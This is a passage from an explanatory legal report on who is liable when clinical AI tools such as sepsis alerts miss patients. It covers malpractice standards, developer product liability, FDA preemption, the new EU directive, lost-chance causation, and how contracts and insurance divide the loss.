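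These percentages do not predict verdicts, because participants decided alone after reading a short text, while real jurors hear opposing experts and deliberate together. Most claims also end before reaching a jury. More than half of the participants sided with the patient even without AI, yet doctors win most American malpractice trials. The differences between groups are therefore more informative than the percentages themselves. The cases also involved cancer drugs and scans rather than risk scores. Jurors can see a bleed on a scan once someone points it out, which makes missing it seem inexcusable. A risk score gives them nothing comparable to look at, but its time stamp shows exactly when the warning appeared.

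### Relying on a tool under pressure

Wrong output can mislead clinicians even when they have time to think. In a randomised experiment published in JAMA in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure. Their diagnoses were 73% accurate without AI. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points when they saw a good model's predictions and fell by about 11 when they saw a deliberately biased model's. Explanations of the biased model's output did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy.

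A doctor could use such results to argue that many competent colleagues would have made the same mistake, while the claimant could use them to argue that the danger was well known and a careful doctor would have guarded against it. The claimant's argument is probably better in law, because the test is what a doctor should do. It may be even stronger against the hospital that chose the tool and trained the staff.

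Few experiments reproduce the pressure of a real shift. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* used a physical simulation, but with only 38 intensive care physicians, about a fifth of whom had some experience of AI research. These participants may have been more alert to the AI's mistakes than a tired, busy doctor would be. A smaller simulation, published in 2024, tracked the eye movements of 19 intensive care physicians. They gave more attention to unsafe recommendations than to safe ones, but did not look more closely at the explanations beside them.

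Courts take pressure on clinicians into account. The restatement's phrase "the same or similar circumstances" includes crowding, and in *Mulholland v Medway NHS Foundation Trust* (2015), the English High Court accepted that the standard must reflect the realities of a busy emergency department. Crowding can excuse a doctor who took 40 minutes to reach the patient because two others were in cardiac arrest. It is a weaker excuse for closing an alert without reading it, because reading it takes only a few seconds.

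### States that protect emergency care

Some American states make malpractice claims over emergency care much harder to win. In Texas, a patient who sues over emergency care in a hospital emergency department must prove "wilful and wanton negligence". The Texas Supreme Court applied this rule in *Marsillo v. Dunnick* (2024), in which a doctor had followed the hospital's guidelines for treating a child's snakebite. The court treated the standard as at least gross negligence, which requires an extreme risk and a doctor who knew of it and went ahead anyway. It found no evidence of gross negligence.

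For emergency care claims, Georgia requires the patient to prove gross negligence, meaning the absence of even slight care, by clear and convincing evidence instead of the usual balance of probabilities. In *Johnson v. Omondi* (2013), an emergency doctor examined a 15-year-old with chest pain after knee surgery, ordered an electrocardiogram and a chest X-ray, and sent him home. The boy later died of blood clots in his lungs. Georgia's Supreme Court held that a jury could find gross negligence despite the examination and tests. Other states have milder rules. Arizona, for example, keeps the ordinary standard of care for emergency claims but requires clear and convincing evidence.

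If the doctor examined the woman with a fever after the alert and wrongly diagnosed a virus, the woman might win in a state with ordinary rules but would probably lose in Texas. The alert helps to prove that the doctor knew of a risk, but a note explaining why sepsis seemed unlikely shows that the doctor did not consider the risk extreme. The woman would have a much better case if the doctor read the alert, saw that she was getting worse and did nothing. The software's log could then prove that the doctor knew of the risk, which Texas plaintiffs usually struggle to do.

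A low score could also weaken the doctor's protection. Both states define an emergency by acute symptoms severe enough to need immediate attention. If a triage tool ranked the patient as non-urgent, her lawyer could argue that the hospital never treated her as an emergency patient, so ordinary negligence should apply. The doctor could fairly answer that the definition depends on her symptoms, not the software's ranking.

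The protection in both states also ends once a patient is stable and can be treated as a non-emergency patient. Many emergency departments hold admitted patients for hours until a bed is free, and prediction tools keep scoring them. A doctor who ignores an alert about one of these patients may have to meet the ordinary standard of care, even though the patient is still in the emergency department.

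## When the developer is liable

State laws that protect emergency care generally cover doctors and hospitals, not software companies, so a patient who cannot win against the doctor may still have a claim against the developer of the alert. She can claim that the tool's design was defective, or that the company failed to warn of a danger, built or maintained the tool negligently, or misrepresented what it could do. To win any of these claims, she must show more than that the tool was wrong about her.

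### When a missed case is a defect

A sepsis alert with a sensitivity of 80% will miss one case in five even when it works as designed. A single missed case is therefore weak evidence that the alert is defective, just as a single false negative is weak evidence that a blood test is defective.

Mello and Guha (2024) report in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* that courts have treated other software errors in much the same way. The medical cases among the 51 decisions they analysed fell into three groups: software that manages care or resources, software that clinicians consult when making decisions, and software inside devices such as infusion pumps. They found that plaintiffs struggled when they could show that the software had made an error but not how or why. The 51 decisions are an imperfect guide to prediction tools because many concerned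 ordinary software, and because cases that settle early leave no decision to study.

Most states also require the patient to show that a reasonable, safer design was available. A lower alert threshold, the obvious candidate, is often a poor one because it can add many false alarms for each extra case caught. For example, an alert might catch 24 of the 30 sepsis cases in every 1,000 visits and give 97 false alarms. If a lower threshold raised sensitivity to 90% but cut specificity to 75%, the alert would catch 27 cases and give about 243 false alarms. That is nearly 50 extra false alarms for each extra case, and the company could argue that no careful hospital would accept that. Many hospitals also chose the threshold themselves.

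The patient has a better argument if another design would have missed fewer cases without many more false alarms. Suppose the software treated a missing laboratory result as normal and gave her a low score. The Sepsis ImmunoScore produces no score when an essential measurement is missing, and COMPOSER returns "indeterminate" when a patient's data look too unfamiliar. She could cite both products as evidence that a safer design was feasible. McGuireWoods' *Decisions in Pelvic Mesh Suit Clarify West Virginia Products Liability Law* describes a 2024 ruling that, under that state's law, the alternative design must substantially reduce the risk of the patient's injury but need not eliminate it. A model that missed 10 cases in 100 instead of 20 should meet that test.

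The developer's own newer version can also serve as the alternative. Federal evidence rules generally stop a plaintiff from using an improvement made after the injury to prove a defect, but they do not exclude one made before it. If the hospital was still running an old version that missed twice as many cases as the new one, the patient could compare them. The developer would reply that it had offered the update and the hospital had not installed it.

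Repeated misses are stronger evidence than a single miss. If a company advertises a sensitivity of 80%, a hospital with 135 sepsis cases a month should expect about 27 misses. If the hospital finds 54 misses in a month, chance is not a plausible explanation for the excess. The patient would still have to find out whether the cause was the model, the hospital's data feed or a different mix of patients.

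Flaws in what the screen displays are easier to prove than flaws in a model. In April 2016 a surgeon in Virginia ordered continuous oxygen monitoring for a 25-year-old man with sleep apnoea who had just had his gall bladder removed. One of the surgeon's menu choices in Cerner's record software moved the start time to 10:00 the next morning, the hospital's default. The order screen still showed 4:34 that afternoon. A second screen showed the correct time, but at the end of a list of 30 orders that the surgeon could approve without scrolling. The man was unresponsive when the surgeon found him the next morning, and he was left with brain damage. Mello and Guha describe the case as one about medication, but the order was for monitoring.

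In *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation*, the trial judge ruled for Cerner without a trial, but in 2022 two of the three appeal judges sent the case back for trial. The plaintiff's experts had relied on published usability standards for medical records. Judge Keenan, writing for the majority, held that a jury could find the design defective under those standards even though the software had passed federal safety certification. Judge Wilkinson dissented because hospital staff had used the software for six years without a similar accident and had made several mistakes of their own. The opinion does not bind other courts, and there is no known verdict. A sepsis alert could have a comparable flaw if, for example, it displayed yesterday's score beside today's date.

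### What the company must warn about, and whom

A company must warn users about dangers it knows of or has reason to know of, unless they are obvious. Clinicians know that every prediction tool misses some patients, so a patient who sues for failure to warn must identify a more specific danger that the company left out.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 patients with sepsis take beta blockers, which slow the pulse, and that the alert misses 10 of those 20 and 10 of the other 80. Its overall sensitivity is 80%, as advertised, but only 50% for patients on beta blockers. If the company's own validation data showed this and the label did not mention it, a patient on beta blockers would have a good claim.

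Customer complaints can prove that a company knew of a problem. In 2009 a doctor at another hospital had told Cerner that its software had delayed a patient's medication until the next day. Keenan held that this was enough to put the company on notice, although the doctor reported no harm. A developer that receives scattered reports of missed sepsis cases should therefore look for what the patients had in common.

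Writing a useful warning is difficult. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* notes that developers must disclose uncertainty and known failures without making the tool useless or overstating its risks. The tool's sensitivity in each important patient group, with margins of error, would be more useful to doctors than a statement that results may vary.

Under the learned intermediary rule, the maker of a prescription drug or device can usually fulfil its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. Nearly all states follow some version of the rule, on the reasoning that the doctor knows the patient and can weigh the risk. The rule suits a sepsis alert because the patient never sees the alert and the company has no practical way to warn her.

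The rule does not protect a company whose warning was inadequate, and a warning about software may never reach the doctor. A vendor might send its accuracy data to the hospital's purchasing committee, while the emergency doctor sees only a red flag on the screen. In the Cerner case, Keenan treated the surgeon as a user whom Cerner had to warn, although the hospital had bought the software. Cerner could still argue at trial that the hospital knew the dangers and should have protected its own staff, but Cerner would have to prove this. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), Washington's Supreme Court held that the maker of a surgical robot had to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon. A careful developer would warn both and show the tool's most important limits beside the score.

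### Negligence and misrepresentation

A negligence claim concerns the developer's conduct. The patient might show that the developer tested the model on patients who were also in the training data, ignored a fall in accuracy or released an update without checking it. The lack of a prospective trial is weaker evidence of negligence. Many courts do not recognise a separate claim for failing to test a product, so the patient would need to show what a trial would have revealed and what a careful developer would then have changed. A trial that found no improvement in patients' outcomes, as RAPIDx AI did, would not necessarily have exposed a defect.

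The decided case most similar to one about a prediction tool involved heart-screening software. In 2015 Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to an Alabama clinic because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic's staff tested him and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose software classified his heart ultrasound results as normal. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner told him, in effect, that he was healthy. He died 17 days later of an undiagnosed congenital heart condition.

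In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (2023), the Alabama Supreme Court rejected a negligence claim against HeartWise by a patient's widow. Under the licence, the clinic's doctors were responsible for interpreting the results and making diagnoses. HeartWise was responsible for entering the data correctly and for the accuracy of the software's rules, but the widow had not alleged a mistake in either. Her own cardiology expert said he was not criticising HeartWise. He testified that the programme suited people in their fifties and that the clinic should not have used it on a man of 29.

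The decision therefore doesn't establish that developers owe patients nothing. It suggests that a patient suing a developer needs an expert who has examined the model, because one who says only that the tool was wrong for this patient helps the developer and hurts the hospital. The claims against the doctors survived only because the doctors had never asked the trial court to dismiss them. Mello and Guha overstate the ruling when they say the case went forward because the doctors should have questioned the software.

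The misrepresentation claim against HeartWise was more successful. The widow had to show that the company made a false statement of fact, that her husband reasonably relied on it, and that it led to his death. She alleged that the company's website promised to detect serious health risks. HeartWise told the court that it offered screening, not diagnosis. The family had looked at the website before booking, and the court held that a jury could find that the website had influenced her husband. One justice disagreed because her husband had written on a clinic form that he heard about it from his sister.

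A patient with sepsis has almost certainly never seen the vendor's advertising, but the vendor may still be liable to the patient for false claims in it. Under a rule in the Restatement (Second) of Torts, someone who carelessly gives false information can be liable for physical harm to third parties when another person reasonably relies on it, so the hospital's reliance could be enough. The claim must still be false, and a sensitivity of 80% measured honestly at one hospital does not become false because another hospital finds 60%. The figure would be misleading if the vendor had counted alerts that came after the first dose of antibiotics as early warnings and had not said so.

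Suing the hospital is sometimes simpler than suing the developer. The Georgia patient whose back was burned by a surgical microscope's lamps sued the hospital instead. In *Henley J. Ambrose v. Saint Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta, Inc*, Judge Miller (2014) held that he could begin without an expert's affidavit, because his complaint did not necessarily question anyone's professional judgement. But a claim about how a model weighs its inputs is unlikely to get far without an expert.

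As of early December 2026, there is no known suit from 2025 or 2026 over a sepsis, triage or deterioration tool. Some patients may have had grounds to sue without knowing it, since their charts do not always show that software scored them.

### Whether software is a product

Under strict product liability, a patient can win without proving that the maker was careless, but the rule applies only to products. Hogan Lovells' *LS&HC Horizons 2023* (2023) reports that most American decisions, along with the American Law Institute's second and third restatements of tort law, suggest that intangible information is not a product. *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020) concerned an algorithm that courts used to estimate defendants' risk. A man had killed someone days after his release from jail, and the victim's mother sued over the algorithm. A federal appeals court held that it was not a product under New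 Jersey law, partly because its developer did not sell it commercially and partly because liability for information could conflict with free speech.

Other courts have been more willing to apply product liability law. The judges in the Cerner case used Virginia's product liability principles without discussing whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of a chatbot app, rather than the ideas expressed in it.

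A sepsis alert's score is information, but how the alert handles missing data and displays warnings is part of its design. The case for treating the alert as a product is stronger if the company sells it inside a bedside monitor, although the patient's injury would be the same either way. Hogan Lovells thinks plaintiffs will increasingly argue that tools are products when companies market them as influencing clinical outcomes, which includes most sepsis alerts.

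Patients can still sue for negligence, as Sampson's widow did, so they lose less on this point than they might fear. In many states, the test for a defective design already resembles negligence because the jury weighs the danger against the cost of a safer alternative.

### When federal law blocks the claim

Preemption means that federal law displaces state-law claims. Under the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, states may not impose safety or effectiveness requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. A jury's verdict counts as a state requirement because it would require the company to change the device's design or label.

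In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held 8–1 that premarket approval of a device blocks most state-law claims by patients against its manufacturer. The FDA approves a specific design and label, and the company generally needs permission to change either in a way that affects safety. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* lists strict liability and negligence in design, testing and labelling among the blocked claims, but only to the extent they would add to federal requirements. A patient can still sue if the company broke an FDA requirement and state law imposes the same duty.

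Courts usually apply this rule firmly. In November 2025 a magistrate judge in New York recommended dismissing most claims over a cochlear implant, as Faegre Drinker's *NY Federal Court Ruling Strengthens FDA Preemption for Class III Device Manufacturers* (2025) reports. The district court adopted almost all of the recommendation in March 2026, according to Reed Smith's *The Narrow Gap Is Not Wide Enough for Wieder* (2026). But in May a Maryland court ruled against the maker of another device with premarket approval. Reed Smith's *DiToto Is a Total Mess* (2026), written by defence lawyers, criticises that decision as badly reasoned.

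Sepsis tools do not need premarket approval, so *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) matters more to their makers. In that case, a patient sued over a pacemaker that had 510(k) clearance. *In the Shadows of Lohr* (2009) explains that the Supreme Court allowed the claims because a finding of substantial equivalence does not impose federal requirements that could displace state ones. Patients can therefore usually sue over the more than 95% of AI devices that reached the market through 510(k) clearance.

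De Novo devices fall between the two cases, because the FDA writes special controls for each new type. The Supreme Court has not decided whether those controls block state claims, and lower courts disagree. *A de novo Look at the FDA's de novo Classification Process* (Ringel and Kenneally, 2023) describes two early rulings, and Tauber (2024), a lawyer who favours preemption, describes two that the companies won.

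| Decision | Device | Ruling on preemption |
|---|---|---|
| *Kelsey v. Alcon* (2019) | Contact lens product with 510(k) clearance and special controls | Blocked claims of defective design and manufacture |
| *Tuttle v. Dexcom* (2021) | Glucose monitor, De Novo | Too early to decide, because the FDA had not yet codified the special controls |
| *Desch v. Merz* (2023) | De Novo device | Not blocked at that stage, because the special controls were too general |
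| *Dickson v. Dexcom* (2024) | The same glucose monitor | Blocked, because the special controls were specific to the device |

The last of these cases resembles a missed sepsis alert. In *Katelyn Dickson versus Dexcom Inc*, in the Western District of Louisiana, a 29-year-old woman with diabetes said that her monitor had not warned her of dangerously low blood sugar and that she crashed her car as a result. She did not allege that Dexcom had broken the FDA's rules, so the court held that her claims would impose requirements beyond the FDA's. It allowed her to try again on the failure-to-warn claim. In a later post, Tauber (2024) reports that the court dismissed that claim too, because she did not have enough new information about the danger and reports of other incidents were not sufficient by themselves.

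The special controls for sepsis software prescribe much of the label, which would help a company argue that a state cannot require a different warning. But they set no minimum sensitivity and do not specify how a model should handle missing data, whereas the controls for glucose monitors include performance requirements that the clinical study must meet. A court could therefore reasonably block a claim about a sepsis tool's label and allow one about its design. Although Bayesian Health used the 510(k) route, it could make the same argument as the maker of the ImmunoScore, because the same special controls apply to both products.

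Simon, Shachar and Cohen (2024), in *Innovating Preemption or Preempting Innovation?*, predict that the Supreme Court would allow claims over De Novo devices, though they are not certain. They also think it should, because the threat of a suit makes companies bear the cost of the risks they create and provides a second safeguard if the FDA misses a problem. Tauber prefers national standards set by the FDA to the varied judgements of juries. His argument is stronger where the FDA has set a standard on the point in dispute, which it has not done for the sensitivity of sepsis alerts.

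A pesticide case has since strengthened the companies' position. In *Monsanto v. Durnell*, decided on 25 June 2026, the Supreme Court held that a patient could not sue over a missing cancer warning when federal law required the company to use the approved label without one. The Court relied heavily on *Riegel* and rejected the argument that new evidence had made the label inadequate. According to Reed Smith's *More on Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), the decision should help device makers. It should help most where the FDA has fixed the wording of a label. Makers of 510(k) devices can often add a warning without a new clearance, so the reasoning applies less well to those devices.

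Developers of software that the FDA has never reviewed have the weakest preemption defence. If decision support is not legally a device, the preemption clause for devices does not apply. If it is a device that the FDA has chosen not to regulate, there are usually no specific federal requirements for state law to contradict. Shen (2026), writing for the Congressional Research Service, concludes that state requirements are most likely to survive where Congress has not addressed how they interact with federal law. The maker of an uncleared sepsis alert probably could not rely on special controls that it had never shown it met. A patient cannot sue merely because the company skipped FDA review, since only the government can enforce the federal Act, but she can bring an ordinary negligence claim.

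*Preemption at the Intersection of Health Care and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that federal agencies review only a fraction of the medical AI that affects care and describes a December 2025 executive order aimed at state AI laws. An executive order cannot by itself abolish negligence claims.

### The new European product liability rules

Claimants in the European Union will soon avoid several of these obstacles. Directive 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It defines software as a product, whether a hospital installs it or uses it over the internet. Liability is strict. A hospital that develops an alert for its own use can also count as a manufacturer.

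Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, which is the existing European test, or the safety that the law requires. The patient does not have to prove that a better design existed, although evidence of one would help. If a product's purpose is to prevent harm, courts must consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. A sepsis alert is arguably such a product, so a missed case is more relevant than it would be in most American states. A missed case still does not prove a defect, because nobody is entitled to expect a tool with a stated sensitivity of 80% to catch every case. Publishing that figure is not a complete defence either, since according to the directive's preamble a manufacturer cannot escape liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect.

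The directive also helps patients obtain evidence. Once a patient has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. American plaintiffs already have broad rights to obtain evidence, and the file in the Cerner case ran to about 32,000 pages. Patients in many European countries have had much less access.

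The court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence that the court ordered.
- The patient shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered.
- The patient shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use.

The second presumption will become more useful in August 2028, when the AI Act's requirements for data quality and accuracy are due to apply to sepsis alerts. The third will seldom help, because a low score for a patient with sepsis is not an obvious malfunction. If the patient proves a defect and her injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court must also presume that the defect caused the injury.

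A further presumption may matter most for machine learning. If the patient still faces excessive difficulty proving a defect or a causal link after the disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity, she need only show that it is likely, and the court must then presume it. Suppose the validation data the company discloses show that the alert missed twice as many cases in patients on beta blockers. She might not be able to explain how the network produced her low score, but she could argue that a defect is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that a correct score would also have been low.

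In most countries, developers can defend themselves by arguing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. But they cannot avoid liability by arguing that the defect appeared after the sale if it came from an update they controlled or from their failure to supply an update needed for safety. This rule should encourage developers to keep checking their models, because accuracy may fall as patients and clinical practice change.

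The directive takes effect through national laws, which it requires member states to have in place by 9 December, although Faegre Drinker's *Significant Drug Device Developments of 2025* (2025) gives the deadline as 6 December. Germany published a draft law in September 2025. If a country is late, a patient there cannot normally rely on the directive against a private company and must use the existing national law. Alerts already on the market also remain under the old rules, although a substantial later modification may bring them under the new ones.

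The directive does not make a hospital liable merely for using a defective alert. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have made it easier for patients to prove fault, including against organisations that use AI. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the defendant's fault had led to the system's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and later did so. A patient in Munich will therefore be able to use the new presumptions against the company that sold the alert, but not against a hospital that ignored it.

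The new directive does not apply in Great Britain, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective goods. It is doubtful whether software sold without a physical product counts as goods under the Act, so a patient may have to prove the developer was negligent. In 2025, the Law Commission announced a review of the Act.

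## Proving causation and dividing the loss

A family that proves the hospital was careless, or the alert defective, can still lose on causation. The family must also prove that the tool's output was wrong, that it changed what staff did, and that different care would have changed the outcome. Suppose the 70-year-old woman with a fever gets a low score, so no alert appears. The doctor sends her home, and she returns 15 hours later in septic shock and dies. Her family may easily show that nobody had tested the alert locally, but still be unable to show that this caused her death.

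### The records that prove each step

The family needs the woman's score history to prove that the output was wrong. If she scored 58 against a threshold of 60, they will probably blame the hospital's choice of threshold. If she scored 12, the model or its data is the more likely cause. An expert who has her inputs and the same version of the model can repeat the calculation. If a blood result reached the software an hour late, and adding it raises her score from 12 to 75, the late data explain the miss and the claim against the developer becomes much weaker. The family must also show that she had sepsis, or was developing it, when the software scored her.

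Causation is harder to prove when no alert appeared, because the family must show what staff would have done if one had. If staff answer only 13% of alerts, as at one health system, the hospital can argue that one more alert would probably have changed nothing. This defence is risky, since such a low rate is itself evidence of negligence. English law also largely blocks it, because under *Bolitho* a hospital cannot escape liability by showing that its doctor would have negligently ignored the warning.

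When an alert did appear, the log shows who saw it and what they did next. This record can hurt a doctor who dismissed the alert. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research finding that such doctors may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. But the log can also help the doctor if it shows that they spent ten minutes at the bedside before dismissing the alert, or that the alert came after the first dose of antibiotics and so made no difference.

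| What the family must prove | Records that help | If nobody kept them |
|---|---|---|
| The output was wrong | Every score with its time, the inputs and when they arrived, the model version, the threshold in force that day | Nobody can repeat the calculation, and experts have to argue from a later version |
| The output changed what staff did | Alert log, times at which staff opened the chart, responses and overrides, the protocol, usual response rates | The case depends on what staff remember years later |
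| Different care would have changed the outcome | Times of examination, antibiotics and fluids, repeated vital signs, laboratory results | Experts have to guess when sepsis began and how long the delay was |

Missing records usually hurt the family more, because they have the burden of proof. The federal rules limit how far a judge can correct for this. A judge may tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party intended to deprive its opponent of them. If the party was merely careless, the judge can do only what is needed to cure the harm to the other side, such as letting the family tell the jury about the loss. Some states are stricter with hospitals. In *Public Health Trust of Dade County v. Valcin* (1987), Florida's Supreme Court held that if a hospital carelessly fails to keep a record that a patient needs to prove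 her case, the hospital must prove that it was not negligent.

These rules apply only once a party has a duty to preserve the records, which generally starts when it should expect a lawsuit. If software deletes its scores after 90 days, it may destroy the evidence before any family has complained, and the court may do nothing about it. The EU's AI Act will require hospitals to keep logs for six months, which is also too short, since patients often have two years or more to sue. A hospital should keep the logs for at least as long as patients can sue, and require the vendor to keep a working copy of each retired version for the same period. An unexpected death within days of discharge is a good reason to copy the patient's data immediately.

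### Fifteen deaths in fifty-five

Suppose that 40% of patients like this woman die if staff treat them on time, and 55% if staff treat them late. Of every 100 patients treated late, 55 die, and 40 of those would have died anyway. Prompt treatment would have saved the other 15, so the chance that it would have saved any one of the 55 is 15/55, or 27%. Civil courts normally require a probability above 50%, so the family gets nothing, even though delay kills 15 of every 100 patients treated late.

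The 60% survival rate with prompt treatment does not show that the woman would probably have survived, because it includes 45 patients who survive even with late treatment. She cannot be one of them, because she died. The family's lawyer could still argue from the 60% figure, and courts often invite this argument by asking whether the patient would probably have survived with proper care. A court that accepted it would award the full loss.

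On the stricter calculation, a family can win on statistics alone only if delay more than doubles the risk of death. This favours the families of patients who were less ill. If delay raises a younger patient's risk from 5% to 12%, the chance that it caused the death is 7/12, or 58%, and the family recovers full damages. Evidence about the individual patient can also raise the probability of causation. If the woman's blood pressure and lactate were normal when she went home, her chance of surviving with prompt antibiotics may have been much better than average.

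A delay of 15 hours is also unusually long. *Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis* (Seymour and colleagues, 2017) studied 49,331 patients in New York and found that each extra hour before staff completed the first treatments was associated with 4% higher odds of death. At that rate, a three-hour delay would raise a 40% risk of death only to about 43%, so the chance that the delay caused a given death would be about 7%. The risk would reach 55% only after roughly 15 hours, which is beyond the 12 hours the study covered. Most missed alerts cause shorter delays than this woman's, so the patients harmed have weaker cases.

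Some courts avoid this result by treating the lost chance of survival as an injury in itself. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), the highest court in Massachusetts told judges to multiply the full damages by the amount the negligence reduced the patient's chance of survival. The woman's chance fell from 60% to 45%, so her family would receive 15% of a $1 million loss, or $150,000.

That is less than the loss the delays caused. The table applies each approach to the 55 families in the example, assuming a loss of $1 million per death. The losses from the 15 avoidable deaths total $15 million.

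| Approach | Each family receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| More likely than not, using the 27% chance | $0 | $0 |
| More likely than not, using the 60% survival rate | $1,000,000 | $55 million |
| Loss of chance, using the 15-point fall | $150,000 | $8.25 million |
| Payment in proportion to the 27% chance | About $273,000 | $15 million |

The Massachusetts formula underpays because all 100 patients lost the same chance of survival, but the 45 who survived have no death to claim for. Paying 27% of full damages for each death would match the harm, but courts that accept loss of chance generally use the fall in the chance of survival. Either approach is arguably fairer than an all-or-nothing rule that lets a hospital repeatedly delay treatment without paying.

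About half of American states accept some form of the rule. Some limit it to patients whose chance was already less than even, which would exclude this woman. Texas, Florida and Tennessee reject it. In Pennsylvania, an expert's evidence that carelessness increased the risk can be enough for a jury to find causation and award full damages. France and several other civil-law countries compensate lost chances. Germany generally does not, but after a gross error it makes the provider prove that the error did not cause the injury. England rejected the rule for medical negligence in *Gregg v Scott* (2005), in which a delayed cancer diagnosis had cut a man's chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The EU's new presumptions of causation apply only to product liability, so they do not help a patient suing for negligence.

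### What a missing trial does to each side

The 40% and 55% in the example describe the effect of late treatment. The family must also show that the tool affected when treatment started, and for most tools nobody has measured this in a trial. Federal courts and most states let an expert testify only if the opinion rests on a reliable method. An expert who says an alert would have brought antibiotics hours earlier must rely on observational studies like the TREWS cohort. The hospital's expert can respond by citing the children's septic-shock trial, which found no such benefit.

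The hospital has a similar problem when the family claims that a low score misled the doctor. It would like to show that doctors miss fewer cases with the tool than without it, but it has only accuracy figures. The family can cite the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, in which a biased model misled doctors, and the hospital cannot easily show that its own tool does not do the same. Because the family bears the burden of proof, the lack of a trial probably hurts the family's case more, but it also deprives a hospital with a good tool of its best defence.

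Even a successful trial would seldom prove what happened to one patient. If a trial confirmed the estimate for COMPOSER, mortality would be 11.4% without the tool and 9.5% with it. The tool could therefore have prevented about 17% of the deaths that occurred without it, far below the 50% threshold that courts usually apply. The result would help more in a state that accepts loss of chance, because the court could use the measured difference directly. It would be even more useful if the comparison departments recorded hidden scores, because researchers could then estimate the benefit for patients the tool would have flagged, rather than the average for everyone with sepsis.

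### Sharing an award between defendants

Suppose the woman's family overcomes these obstacles and wins $1 million. The jury assigns 50% of the fault to the hospital, 30% to the developer and 20% to the doctor. Under joint and several liability, which applies in England and some American states, the family can collect the whole sum from any defendant, and that defendant can seek contributions from the others. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. Many states combine the two. In Texas, a defendant normally owes the others' shares only if it was more than 50% responsible, so this hospital would owe only $500,000.

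If the developer is a start-up that has since gone bankrupt, the family in Texas would lose the developer's $300,000 share. In a state with joint and several liability, the hospital would have to pay it. Many prediction tools are made by small companies, so a hospital in such a state should examine a vendor's finances as well as its accuracy figures.

Damages caps also influence whom the family sues. Texas limits compensation for pain, grief and similar losses in claims against doctors and hospitals, but the limit does not cover an ordinary software company. A retired woman has little lost income, so most of her family's damages fall into the capped category. This gives the family's lawyer a strong reason to sue the developer as well and to argue that it bears a larger share of the blame.

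In a state that awards damages only for the lost chance, the hospital would pay $75,000, the developer $45,000 and the doctor $30,000 under the same division. A lawyer working for a third of the award would earn $50,000, which might not cover the cost of experts on both sepsis and software. Many families with a valid claim of this kind will probably not find a lawyer.

### How contracts move the loss

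The contract between a hospital and a developer does not normally stop a patient from suing either of them, but it can change who finally pays. An indemnity clause requires one party to cover the other's losses. If the hospital agreed to indemnify the developer for all claims arising from clinical use, the hospital must also cover the developer's $300,000, bringing its total to $800,000. Other clauses disclaim the developer's responsibility for clinical decisions or limit its liability to the fees it received in the previous year. A developer that indemnified the hospital but capped the payment at a $100,000 annual fee would cover little of a serious claim.

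In the Alabama heart-screening case, a licence that left medical decisions to doctors helped HeartWise defeat the negligence claim but not the claim about its advertising (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). A vendor therefore cannot count on such a clause to protect it from liability for false promises.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' group, criticises vendors' indemnification clauses in a new framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). According to Stanford HAI, Mello advises hospitals to use licensing contracts to make developers bear a fair share of liability, and to negotiate over disclaimers that shift it to users. Negotiations may be harder with the largest AI companies. Brian Anderson, head of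 the Coalition for Health AI, describes a "standoff" between health systems and leading AI laboratories over who will be responsible for AI agents (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*).

A fair contract would assign each risk to whoever controls it. The vendor would cover defects in the model, unannounced changes and inaccurate statements about performance. The hospital would be responsible for its data feed, its threshold and its staff's response. The cap on the vendor's liability should match its insurance limit instead of its fees, and the contract should require the vendor to hand over logs after an injury. The hospital should also ask for proof of insurance each year, because an indemnity from a company with no money is worth little without it.

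### Malpractice cover and AI exclusions

Doctors' malpractice policies cover negligent professional care, and most would ordinarily cover a doctor who wrongly trusted or ignored an alert. Hospitals buy similar cover for themselves and their employees. Developers are more likely to have a gap in their cover, because a technology company's professional policy often excludes bodily injury and its general liability policy may exclude professional services. A patient's death could then fall outside both policies.

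In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording that many American insurers use, introduced exclusions for generative AI that insurers can add to general liability policies. One removes cover for bodily injury arising from generative AI, but a hospital's malpractice cover is usually separate from its general liability cover. W. R. Berkley, an insurer, has drafted a much wider exclusion for some professional and management policies, which removes cover for claims based on any actual or alleged use of AI.

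A sepsis score is not generative AI in the everyday sense, but whether the exclusion applies depends on the policy's definition. Verisk's wording refers to models that learn from data and can create "content or responses". An insurer could argue that a score is a response, and the hospital could reply that the definition's examples are text, images, audio, video and code. It would be harder to argue that the exclusion doesn't cover San Diego's language-model version of COMPOSER. The words "arising from" can also be read broadly. If a doctor ignored a correct alert, the insurer might say that the death arose from the use of AI, even though the mistake was entirely the doctor's.

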